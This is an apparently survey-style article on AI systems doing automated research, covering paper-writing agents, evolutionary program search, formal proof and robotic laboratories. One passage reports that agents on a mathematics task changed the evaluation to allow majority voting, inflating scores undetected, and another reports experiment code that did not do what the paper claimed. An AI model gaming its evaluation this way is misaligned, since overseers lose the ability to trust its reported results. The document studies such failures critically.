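Lu and colleagues used the reviewer to compare papers written with different base models, from GPT-4 to models of mid-2025. Papers from newer models scored higher, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). Papers from the most recent models came close to the borderline for acceptance at a workshop, a smaller and less selective meeting attached to a conference. Scores also rose when the tree search could try more experiments. Sakana AI calls the trend across models a scaling law, which is a strong term for averages of three or six papers per model, graded by another language model. An upward trend is plausible because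 better models write better code, but some of the gain may come from better prose.

### A blind test with human reviewers

In 2025 the team submitted three manuscripts from the template-free version to an ICLR workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which welcomes negative results. The conference's leadership, the workshop's organisers and a university ethics board had approved the experiment. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review were AI-generated, but not which, and they could opt out of reviewing such papers. The team decided in advance to withdraw all three whatever the reviewers decided, because the field had no agreed rules for publishing AI-generated papers.

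People did not edit the manuscripts, but they gave the system the workshop's theme and chose which work to take forward. From 161 initial ideas came 37 complete manuscripts, and people picked the three from these. They checked that each idea suited the workshop, that the code ran and did what the paper described, and that the formatting was correct.

One manuscript, which reported a failed attempt to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar elements, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 placed it in the top 45% of submissions at a workshop that accepted 70%. The other two manuscripts scored too low to be accepted. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the successful paper. But Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) notes that the organisers skipped their usual final review because of the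 planned withdrawal, and could in theory still have rejected it.

So the system can write a paper that experts who do not know its origin consider good enough for a workshop. We can infer very little from the test about how often it can do so. One success in three is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere between about 1% and 91% (a 95% confidence interval), and these were the best three of 37 papers. Without the selection, the system would have produced the same papers at a greater total cost, as Lu and colleagues argue, but someone would still have had to find them among the other 34. People also checked the system's work by rejecting faulty code, so they deserve part of the credit for the result.

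Passing review does not establish that the findings are correct either. The team reviewed the three papers itself and judged that one was good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference. It also found citation errors. One paper credited the LSTM, a well-known type of neural network from 1997, to a 2016 work by someone else.

### When reviewers also read the code

Conference reviewers rarely examine the code behind a paper. They assume that the authors ran the experiment they describe, which is risky when an agent did the work. *CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested how much difference a code review makes. The system combines ideas from pairs of published papers, and it also receives a library of short working programs so that it proposes experiments it can build. Its experiments studied AI agents in simulated environments such as text games.

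For each idea, the system made five independent attempts to write and run the experiment, because the same plan often led to quite different code, and then compared the results. The 250 attempts cost $4.23 each on average. Only 41% finished, and most of the others ran out of time or debugging steps. These runs used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, so the completion rate is weak evidence about current agents.

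| Step | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Ideas generated | About 2,000 |
| Ideas an expert chose to run | 50 |
| Discoveries the system flagged | 19 |
| Passed by most of three outside scientists who read the papers | 13 |
| Passed after an expert also read the code and repeated the experiment | 6 |

More than half of the discoveries that passed the outside review failed the closer inspection. In three cases, all the outside reviewers had found the work sound and new, but the effect disappeared with a larger sample. Another paper reported that an agent did better when it checked its map of the environment before using it, but the code built the map and never used it, and both agents acted at random. Jansen and colleagues found such errors hard to spot because the code may contain most of the described method and be wrong in only a line or two.

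The six remaining discoveries are modest. One is that a language model's confidence in its predictions about a text game correlates only weakly with their accuracy. The outside reviewers rated all the discoveries as incremental at best. The expert who made the final check was one of the system's developers, but his role was to veto results, and he rejected seven.

People also picked the source papers and ideas behind the six discoveries, supplied the working programs and wrote two or three sentences of advice on each idea. When Jansen and colleagues ran the same 50 ideas without the advice, four of the six discoveries reappeared. A fully automatic pilot with 100 ideas produced two discoveries that passed an internal review. Results varied so much between runs that these comparisons are only suggestive, but choosing the ideas seems to have mattered more than giving advice on them.

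### Longer runs and a shared record

Kosmos (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) is a system for analysing data that scientists have already collected. A scientist supplies a dataset and a broad objective. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten tasks to analyse the data or search the literature. It adds summaries of the results to a shared record, called a structured world model, and uses that record to choose the next tasks. A run lasts up to 12 hours and involves, on average, about 200 separate agent runs, 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers.

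Every statement in Kosmos's final reports links to a published paper or to the analysis behind it. To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked experts to check them without seeing Kosmos's code or sources. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they published.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
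| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The interpretations are the least reliable part of a report, and they are usually what a reader wants from it. There are only 19 of them, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 80%. A gap is likely, but its size is uncertain.

In one of its successful runs, Kosmos took its interpretation further than the data allowed. It received measurements of small molecules in the brains of mice, and researchers had cooled some of the mice by activating certain neurons. Cooling protects the brain from injury, and the task was to find out which chemical changes might explain this. Kosmos concluded that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, which matched the still unpublished conclusion of the scientists who had collected the data. But it also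 ruled out that the brains were making these molecules from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data could not settle this, because the measurements gave the amount of each molecule at one moment and the question depends on how fast the brain was making it.

Mitchener and colleagues, most of whom work at the company behind Kosmos or collaborated with it, also estimated how long a person would need to do work similar to that of one run. Scientists who had supplied the problems estimated 6.14 months on average. A separate calculation allows 15 minutes for each of 1,500 papers and two hours for each of 166 analyses, which comes to about 707 hours, or 4.1 months. But a person would probably not read 1,500 papers to answer one of these questions, and neither estimate accounts for the one statement in five that was wrong.

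### Keeping claims tied to evidence

Sakana AI's newest system tries to prevent several of these failures. In *The Agentic Scientist*, published in October, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) begin by observing that fully autonomous agents have a limited "ideation radius", meaning they stay close to ideas they already have. They also describe the agents' search as short-sighted hill climbing, which can reduce an agent to a flexible tool for tuning settings.

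The pipeline begins with a precise task, which consists of a starting program, a program that scores candidates during the search and, optionally, another that tests the winner afterwards. Researchers can write these themselves or have an agent draft them from a short brief, though drafting still fails on some larger tasks. Several workers then explore different hypotheses in parallel. Within each worker, one agent, which can't run anything, writes a hypothesis, a plan and the requirements the experiment must meet. A separate agent carries out the plan. These documents record what the experiment was meant to test, which makes a mismatch like the unused map in CodeScientist easier to detect. After each cycle, the workers share what they learned.

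Once the search ends, the system runs ablations on the best program, each undoing one change. It then writes the paper, along with a list that links each claim to the result behind it. An auditing agent checks the draft against the data and returns it if the claims are too strong.

However, a program becomes a worker's new best if it runs correctly and scores higher than the previous best, even if it does not meet every requirement. The requirements also cover only what someone thought to include. In one task, agents had to improve a method for training a language model to solve mathematics problems. In two of three runs, agents using Kimi K3 also changed the evaluation so that the trained model could answer several times and take a majority vote. This raised the score without improving the training. Neither the scoring program nor the listed requirements detected the change, and Lange and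 colleagues found it only when they inspected the programs by hand.

Researchers used an early version of the system to help write a paper that ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted as a talk. The paper is about error diffusion, which trains neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method of working out how each weight contributed to an error. People chose the topic, the benchmarks and the initial requirements. The system worked out how to send errors for different categories to different parts of the network, which extended the method from two categories to many. The extended method reached 96.7% accuracy on handwritten digits and 61.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. People then prepared further experiments in which networks trained with the method learned to control simulated robots.

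Before submission, the researchers checked the code, the results and every reference. They added text equal to 17.5% of the manuscript's length and deleted 10.7%. They changed a claim that error diffusion "significantly exceeds" the standard method on the robot tasks to "performs on par". They also removed citations that did not support the claims attached to them, and added the original source for error diffusion, which the system had missed. The three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject. The bar was higher than at the 2025 workshop, but the paper is evidence of what researchers can do with the system, and provides little evidence of what the system would have produced alone.

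Lange and colleagues ran 70 autonomous campaigns on five machine-learning tasks with different models. Papers from newer models again tended to get higher scores from the automated reviewer. Better-performing programs tended to lead to better-rated papers, but the correlation was moderate (*r* = 0.44), and neither program performance nor paper ratings measure whether an idea is new. On the mathematics task, the best program raised accuracy on unseen problems from 47.8% to 68.0% by combining techniques from recent papers, many of which the base model had probably seen in training. This is useful engineering, and it fits Lange and colleagues' complaint about narrow ideas.

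Another autonomous run worked on a method that turns a document into a small set of changes to a language model's weights, so that the model can answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. A long document produces several sets of changes, and when the method combined them, the model confused one fact with another. The agent, running on Claude Opus 5, tried new network designs and extra training objectives, but none got past 51.7% accuracy. It then used the question to select which set of changes to apply, which raised accuracy to 90.8%, and two smaller improvements brought it to 98.0%. The system's paper concludes that the method's problem was finding the right part of the document, not the network's capacity or training. The ablations support this explanation for retrieving four-digit numbers hidden in long texts, but Lange and colleagues have not yet tested it on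 ordinary documents.

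## What can be found when a program checks every candidate?

A program can score an agent's experiments, but someone still has to judge the paper's conclusions. For some problems, though, a program can check the answer. It can count how many boxes a packing method uses, or go through a formal proof line by line. A language model can then propose thousands of wrong answers with little harm, because the program rejects them.

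### Evolving a program

The usual method is evolutionary program search, which keeps a population of programs and prompts a language model to write new ones based on the best so far.

```
population = [starting program, with its score]
repeat:
    examples  = choose two programs, favouring high scores
    candidate = ask the model for a better version
    output    = run(candidate)
    if output is valid:
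        add candidate to population with evaluate(output)
return the highest-scoring program
```

People supply the starting program and an evaluator that scores outputs. Unlike autoresearch, the loop also keeps weaker programs, because they may contain ideas that become useful later.

In one toy problem, the goal is to choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to 9 so that no three are evenly spaced, as 3, 5 and 7 are. A fixed part of the program goes through the numbers in order of priority, with ties going to the smaller number, and takes each one that doesn't break the rule. The model writes only the formula that sets the priorities. The score is how many numbers the program takes.

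| Round | Priority | Numbers taken | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Smallest first | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 4 | Keep |
| 1 | Odd numbers first | 1, 3, 7, 9 | 4 | Keep |
| 2 | Highest 1/(*x* − 5) first | None (crash) | – | Discard |
| 3 | Farthest from 5 first | 1, 2, 4, 8, 9 | 5 | Keep |

The formula in round 2 divides by zero when *x* is 5, so the program crashes. In round 3 the model gets the two stored programs again. One of them took numbers near both ends of the range, and a formula that favors the ends more strongly takes five numbers. A computer can confirm that five is the maximum by trying all 512 subsets. Real problems have far too many possibilities to try them all.

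### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Researchers had used language models to evolve code for simulated robots before Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied the method to open problems in mathematics in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). Most later work of this kind grew out of their system, Google DeepMind's FunSearch.

FunSearch's best-known result is on the cap set problem, which resembles the toy problem in more dimensions. A cap set is a collection of grid points with no three in a line. Each point has *n* coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, and lines may wrap around the edges of the grid. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. As in the toy problem, the model wrote only the priority function.

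Romera-Paredes and colleagues used Codey as the model, choosing speed over quality, and drew about a million samples from it to get their results. Each prompt contained two earlier functions in order of score, labelled version 0 and version 1, and an empty version 2 for the model to fill in. To keep the search from getting stuck on one mediocre idea, FunSearch divided its population of programs into separate "islands". Every four hours it deleted the worse half of the islands and restarted each from the best program on a surviving one. Even so, only 4 of 140 runs found the 512-point set.

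FunSearch's output is a short program, which people can read more easily than a list of points. In a related problem, Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that a successful program treated 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within a group left its solution unchanged. They then restricted the search to solutions with this kind of symmetry. The size of the largest cap set in *n* dimensions grows roughly like *C*ⁿ, and the new solutions raised the lower bound on *C* from 2.2180 to 2.2202. That was the largest improvement in 20 years, although the best upper bound is still 2.756. FunSearch had reached 2.2184 before anyone spotted the symmetry, so much of the gain came from people reading the program and changing the search.

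AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary coding agent (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025) that generalizes the method. It can handle much larger pieces of code than FunSearch, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, and works on any task for which someone can write an evaluator.

One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to find faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method for two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4×4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a procedure that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, which anyone can check with algebra. It was the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in that setting in 56 years. AlphaEvolve found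 the procedure by evolving a program that searches for such procedures, and Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the changes to that program took 15 mutations.

Judging how often the method works takes results on more than one problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a broader trial by a group of mathematicians. On the first 67 problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on 8. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, thinks an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of these results, but no single person is an expert in all of the areas.

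The method does not depend on Google's software. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

### Searching for scientific software

Much of science depends on programs that can be scored, for example by the error of their forecasts. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a system built at Google to search for such programs. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

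ERA builds a tree of programs, as The AI Scientist does, but it uses a formula instead of a language model to choose which one to extend. It picks the program with the highest value of

*r* + *c* · (1/*T*) · √*N* / (1 + *V*)

Here *r* is higher for programs that rank better, *T* is the number of programs so far, and *V* counts a program and all its descendants. *N* is the sum of *V* over the whole tree, and Aygün and colleagues set the constant *c* to 1. The second term favours programs that the search has rarely built on. ERA's prompt can include a research idea, such as a summary of a published method.

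Aygün and colleagues developed ERA on 16 data-science competitions and then tested it on six scientific tasks, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the base model.

| Task | Baseline | ERA's result |
|---|---|---|
| Combine data on gene activity from different experiments | ComBat, the best published method on a public leaderboard | Overall score 14% higher |
| Forecast US hospital admissions for COVID-19 | Combined forecast of the expert teams that report to the CDC | Average error score of 26, against 29 (lower is better) |
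| Forecast 97 sets of time series | Leaderboard of May 2025 | Beat every entry, using a separate program for each set |
| Label land use in aerial images | Results in recent papers | Overlap with the correct labels above 0.80, ahead of those papers |
| Predict the activity of 71,721 neurons in a young zebrafish | A model that works on video of the brain | Lower error except one step ahead, where a second search took the lead |
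| Compute 19 difficult integrals | A standard Python function that got all of them wrong | 17 correct to within 3% |

The baselines vary in strength. Aygün and colleagues selected the integrals because the standard function failed on them, so the integrals row shows how many of those failures ERA fixed. The COVID-19 baseline is much stronger because it combines forecasts from dozens of expert teams.

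The gene-activity task has the most convincing test. Experiments differ in equipment and procedure, and the effects can look like biological differences. The software has to remove these effects and keep the real differences between cells. ERA used 20,000 cells from one dataset for its search, and the final test used six other datasets with 1.7 million cells in total. Its best program combined two published methods. ComBat first removes overall differences between experiments, and BBKNN then links similar cells across them. When Aygün and colleagues removed the ComBat step, the score fell.

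They tried 87 ideas on this task, and 40 of the resulting programs beat every published method on the leaderboard.

| Source of the idea | Programs | Beat the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods, or no idea supplied | 11 | 6 |
| Combinations of two of those | 55 | 29 |
| Gemini Deep Research, a literature-search agent | 9 | 4 |
| AI co-scientist, a system that generates hypotheses | 12 | 1 |

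ERA did best when it started from or combined ideas that people had already worked out. The last two groups are small, but they provide little evidence that ideas from AI agents were better than those from the literature.

Any search benefits from making many attempts, so Aygün and colleagues also compared ERA with the best of 1,000 independent attempts by the same model. ERA did better in 9 of 10 comparisons, across five models and two tasks, using only 128 programs. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it reduced the error score for flu forecasts from 92.39 to 72.70. The search helps less when a model often writes a good program on its first attempt. On the gene-activity task, scores typically vary by about 0.01 between runs. The gaps for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 were smaller than that, and GPT-5 did slightly better without the search.

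### Formal proof

Formal proof is the strictest case, because the checker accepts or rejects every step. Suppose we want to prove in Lean that the square of an odd number is odd. An odd number has the form 2*k* + 1, so we need a whole number *j* for which (2*k* + 1)² = 2*j* + 1. If the model proposes *j* = 2*k*² + 2*k*, Lean can expand both sides and accept the step. If it proposes *j* = 2*k*² + *k*, Lean rejects the step, even if the model's explanation is persuasive.

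Lean also shows what remains to be proved, so an agent can repair the failed step without starting again. Developers also use the checker's verdict to train models. Ding and colleagues list several series of models, including DeepSeek-Prover, that rely on a proof checker during training or search.

In 2023 Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving to be outside FunSearch's scope, because the search needed a score that rewards partial progress and a proof is either right or wrong. Newer models often find a complete proof without such a score. In August 2026 OpenAI released new results on ten well-known open problems, found by an internal version of its Astra model. Finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000, according to a company statement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The model found the arguments in ordinary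 mathematical language, and people used it to turn them into manuscripts. It translated each argument into Lean only after that, so the proof checker confirmed the results but did not guide the search.

### The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

OpenAI's next release, on October 6, 2026, was much larger: 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open research problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so about one in eleven led to a posted result.

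About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the formal mathematics blog Xena. A day after releasing the papers, OpenAI withdrew three that had no Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction the other two relied on.

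A wrong sign is an ordinary mistake, and it is hard to see in a long argument because every later step can follow correctly from the false line. Lean would have rejected that line. Without a formal proof, OpenAI missed the error while preparing the release, and it spread to the papers that built on it. Three withdrawals is a small number given that about 400 of the manuscripts had no Lean code, but it includes only the errors that someone has found. A false result is also more dangerous in a large release, because a model can write papers that depend on it faster than people can read them.

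Xena counts 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes the passage, which gives the example of Paper 194, on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960. The main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which is impressive in itself but is not the full conjecture. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more.

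The same distinction matters for six papers that OpenAI posted this month. They claim to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's standard smooth structure. One counterexample would disprove it, and according to a separate build report, Lean accepted a proof of one. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) separates this broader claim from the theorem that Lean checked.

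Even when the code does state a main theorem, the formal statement may not match what the mathematician meant. For example, Lean will accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7, because no such number exists. Few people would miss this error, but a similar one can occur in a definition hundreds of lines before the theorem. An author can also tell Lean to assume a fact without proof, so readers need to check what a theorem assumes. Xena recommends testing AI-written Lean code before trusting it, and says that nobody has yet done this systematically for the October release. The checker can also have bugs, and Lean has had at least one that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it never accepts a false proof.

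A Lean proof is still good evidence, because the definitions and final statement that people must read are usually far shorter than the proof. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) describe AI as remarkably good at both formal and informal proof. They support formalising mathematics on a large scale, but warn that a rushed effort would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

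### Does success here carry over to empirical science?

ERA provides the best evidence that programs found this way can also work on new data, because most of its tasks use real measurements and some of its programs worked well on data from new sources. FunSearch similarly used small examples to evolve a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive, then tested it on a set of larger problems. There, the rule used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.94% more for a standard method.

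The results for COVID-19 forecasts are more mixed. ERA's main model beat the experts' combined forecast over the season, with an average error score of 26 against 29. But on three weeks in April 2025 that Aygün and colleagues had set aside as a test, the main model scored 14.39 and the combined forecast scored 12.85, so the main model's error was about 12% higher. Fourteen other ERA programs beat the combined forecast on those weeks. The best scored 11.63 and had ranked second in the preceding validation weeks, so its success was probably not just luck. Still, three weeks is a short test, and a health department would have needed to choose the right program in advance.

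The comparison over the whole season also gives ERA an advantage. ERA used hospital data as they stood on May 1, 2025, after any corrections, while the expert teams had to forecast each week with the figures available at the time. Aygün and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored this difference. A live trial over a full season would show how ERA performs under the same conditions as the teams.

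A program can also predict well for the wrong reason. In a later project, researchers used ERA's search to model the brain of a simulated zebrafish. Without further constraints, the search produced models that predicted neural activity through statistical shortcuts. When the researchers supplied the wiring diagram, the search recovered the mechanisms that drove the activity. They could tell the difference because they knew the simulated fish's circuit. With a real animal, both kinds of model might score well, and nobody would have the right answer to check them against. Aygün and colleagues distinguish optimising predictive models from scientific discovery, which requires reasoning about causes and theories.

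Someone must also design the score, which can be fairly easy in mathematics. When ERA's search looked for an exact formula for the gravitational radiation from cosmic strings (hypothetical thin defects in space), the evaluator compared each proposed formula with a precise numerical calculation at random settings. The search found six different derivations. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve users, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. A careless score makes score gaming more likely, and in a new field the experts may not yet know what a good answer looks like.

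Ding and colleagues count FunSearch and AlphaEvolve among the clearest successes of the language-model era because a program, rather than the model, decides what to keep. Their survey, which mostly covers machine-learning research, also includes nine systems that work in a closed loop. Only one of the nine had an externally validated check inside the loop, and it was built before language-model agents existed. So success with automatic evaluators is good evidence about other tasks where a score is easy to compute and accurately reflects the goal, including many in data analysis, but much weaker evidence about research in which choosing what to measure is part of the problem.

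Time is a further obstacle. FunSearch needed about a million samples. If each one required a day in the laboratory, with 150 tests running at once, the search would take 18 years. Each of ERA's gene-activity searches used 500 programs, which would take about 16 months to test at one a day. Better models and search methods are reducing the number of attempts to what a laboratory could manage. But Fang and colleagues point out that biological results are also noisy. A failed experiment may mean that the hypothesis is false, or only that the cells died.

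## What changes when the experiment happens in a laboratory?

A laboratory experiment takes hours or days, uses up material, and can go wrong without producing an error message. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used a language model to direct chemistry experiments. Their system, Coscientist, used GPT-4 as its planner. According to King, it combined the model with internet and documentation search, code execution and automated equipment. Documentation matters because each instrument accepts only its own commands, which may not be in the model's training data.

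*The autonomous AI scientist landscape*, Scripps AI Enablement's 2026 survey of 65 systems, finds the most complete closed loops in chemistry and materials science, where software both chooses the experiments and operates the equipment. The evidence of useful findings is strongest in biology and medicine, although people did the laboratory work in some of the best-known cases.

### From a sentence to a measurement

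In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) describe the yeast laboratory of King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The laboratory uses an updated version of the robot Eve. One experiment there began with the hypothesis that yeast with less arginine, an amino acid, is more resistant to caffeine.

The hypothesis came from a program rather than a language model. The program searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for logical patterns. A regression then linked these patterns to amino-acid levels that other researchers had measured in thousands of strains, each missing one gene. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, and for each amino acid the system picked the one with the greatest weight.

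GPT-4o then wrote a plan, using a prompt that described the laboratory's protocols and limits. The plan tested the hypothesis in reverse, by feeding yeast extra arginine to see whether caffeine harmed the yeast more. Software also chose a control, the amino acid alanine, which the regression had not linked to caffeine resistance. A second agent picked the best of several plans, and a person checked it for safety. When Brunnsåker and colleagues tried hypotheses that combined several conditions, the models sometimes got the logic backwards by confusing an increase with a decrease.

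A third agent turned the plan into a machine-readable file. Software checked the file against the hypothesis and, if the check failed, had the model rewrite the file up to three times. But a correctly formatted file can still contain wrong numbers. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that GPT-5 once converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. The robots filled a whole plate with reactions that contained only two sugars and could not work.

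At Chalmers, other software used the file to lay out the plate and list the volumes for a liquid-handling robot. The robot mixed the ingredients, and the yeast grew for 20 hours while an instrument tracked how cloudy each well became. A robot can follow its commands exactly and still deliver the wrong amount, because some liquids are too thick to dispense accurately and some ingredients come out of solution.

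Next, robots stopped the cells' chemistry with methanol at −80 °C and extracted their contents with boiling ethanol. A mass spectrometer measured the small molecules in the extracts. Such instruments drift, and traces of one sample can carry over into the next, so the software randomised the order of the samples and added blanks and reference samples. Across all the experiments, 336 of the 976 samples of biological material were only for quality control.

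Finally, a program discarded outliers and estimated how each ingredient affected growth. Caffeine alone cut growth by 53.4%, and arginine alone cut it by 2.5% for each millimolar (mM, a unit of concentration). If the two acted independently, yeast given caffeine and 1 mM of arginine would grow 0.466 × 0.975 = 0.454 times as much as untreated yeast. The measured growth was lower by another 19.0% per mM of arginine, or 0.454 × 0.81 = 0.368 times that of untreated yeast. So arginine does make caffeine more harmful, as hypothesized.

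Alanine, the control, should have made no difference, but 5 mM of it also made caffeine more harmful, by 31.6%. The same amount of arginine has an effect of about 65% (1 − 0.81⁵), so Brunnsåker and colleagues count the result as specific to arginine. It would be safer to say that arginine has the stronger effect.

### Nine hypotheses about yeast

The system tested nine hypotheses in this way, using data it already had for the last one.

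| Added to the yeast | Source of stress | Predicted resistance | Observed resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Lower | Higher |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Higher | Lower |
| Lysine | Concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher |
| Arginine | Lithium | Higher | No clear change |
| Proline | Lactic acid | Higher | No clear change |
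| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Higher | Higher |
| Proline | Formic acid | Lower | No clear change |

Three of the nine predictions were right. Six experiments showed a clear effect, and the predicted direction was correct in three of them, which is what guessing would achieve on average. Nine predictions are too few to show whether the method does better than chance. According to the hypotheses, resistance should change because the nutrient builds up inside the cell. Only two of the three correct predictions, those for arginine and caffeine, were accompanied by that build-up.

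The aminoadipate hypothesis came from the system's own data. After glutamate failed to behave as predicted with formic acid, software looked for molecules in the yeast that correlated with better growth under that stress. It chose the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock. Aminoadipate then appeared to protect the yeast slightly, by 7% per mM. However, aminoadipate and formic acid are each very toxic on their own, and Brunnsåker and colleagues warn that this may distort the result. Suppose each cuts growth to 10% of normal. If their effects are independent, growth with both should be 1% of normal. But if the instrument can't measure growth below 2%, the yeast will seem to grow twice as well as predicted, even though neither compound protects it.

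People set the scope of the research, prepared the stock solutions and long-term reference samples, moved some plates between machines, carried files between computers that were not networked, and reviewed each experiment for safety. In Wik (2026), *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, King and his colleague Ievgeniia Tiukova say that for now such systems will support scientists rather than replace them, by taking over more of the routine work of forming and testing hypotheses.

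Brunnsåker and colleagues say that hand-written rules could have replaced the language model, GPT-4o, in some steps, but would have taken longer to develop. The model's main contribution was to connect abstract hypotheses to practical experiments. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might handle the more complicated hypotheses that it got wrong.

### Time, cost and noise

Autoresearch, the program that tunes a small language model, gets a result every five minutes. Laboratories are much slower.

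| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| Yeast culture at Chalmers | 20 hours, plus chemical analysis |
| Round of protein experiments at the company Ginkgo Bioworks | About a month |
| Making a new inorganic compound by hand | From two weeks to over six months |

The last row comes from the materials scientist Gerbrand Ceder, in Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab*. At Ginkgo, the reactions usually took 20 hours, or up to 30 when the laboratory was busy, so most of each month was spent on other work. Some fields are speeding up. *AI-Driven De Novo Binder Design*, a 2026 review of protein design, describes a move from monthly cycles to weekly or daily ones, which are hard to sustain without automation.

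Most of the money goes on setting up the laboratory. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that a system for studying microbes from cows' guts cost $1 million, and that a Ginkgo installation at a US national laboratory cost $47 million. After that, a single test can be cheap. At the prices Smith and colleagues used, the ingredients for a plate of 384 tiny reactions cost about $10, not counting the plate, the machines or the staff. One attempt by CodeScientist, which works only in software, cost $4.23.

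Noise is harder to avoid. In the first Ginkgo experiments, identical reactions on the same plate varied by more than 40% (the standard deviation as a share of the mean). Staff later reduced this to a median of 17%. Suppose one mixture makes 10% more protein than another. To detect that difference four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs roughly

16 × (*c* / 0.10)²

wells of each mixture, where *c* is the variation. That is 256 wells at 40% and 46 at 17%. Ginkgo used four, which is sensible when screening for large differences but too few to detect small ones.

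Testing thousands of mixtures also means that some will look good by chance. The last Ginkgo round tested 7,809, with four wells each and 17% variation between wells. Even if all the mixtures were equally good, the top result would be about a third above the average. Smith and colleagues retested the leading mixtures, which removes most of this effect.

### A cheaper way to make a protein

Smith and colleagues, from OpenAI and Ginkgo, set out to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins in a mixture of extract from broken-up bacteria, a DNA template, and ingredients such as amino acids, salts and an energy source, instead of in living cells. The test protein glows green, so the robots could measure the yield by its brightness.

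GPT-5 designed batches of mixtures for 384-well plates. Software rejected any design that the robots could not carry out, so GPT-5 had to generate about twice as many designs as the team needed. The robots ran the designs that passed, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws.

People changed a good deal between rounds.

| Round | Plates | What people changed during or after it |
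|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | Reformulated ingredients to make dispensing more accurate |
| 1 | 32 | Bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, for later rounds |
| 2 | 64 | Switched to a different DNA template and improved the cell extract |
| 3 | 48 | Gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis software, more data and a paper on the best existing recipe |
| 4 | 62 | No major change |
| 5 | 128 | Selected designs with scoring rules written by experts |

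The lowest cost was $422 per gram, 40% below the $698 of the best existing recipe. Results improved most in round 3, the first to use both the new materials and GPT-5's new tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that it is hard to tell how much each contributed, because they changed at the same time.

The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams of protein it makes. The earlier recipe cost $1,676 per litre and made 2.4 grams, while the new one costs about $1,283 and makes 3.04 grams. About $330 of the $393 saved per litre comes from using less cell extract and less DNA, the two most expensive ingredients. GPT-5 did not choose those reductions, because Ginkgo's standard protocol fixed both amounts. It found cheaper combinations of the other ingredients, which made more protein even with less extract and DNA. Ginkgo's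 improved extract may also account for some of the higher yield, because the figures for the earlier recipe come from another laboratory's paper.

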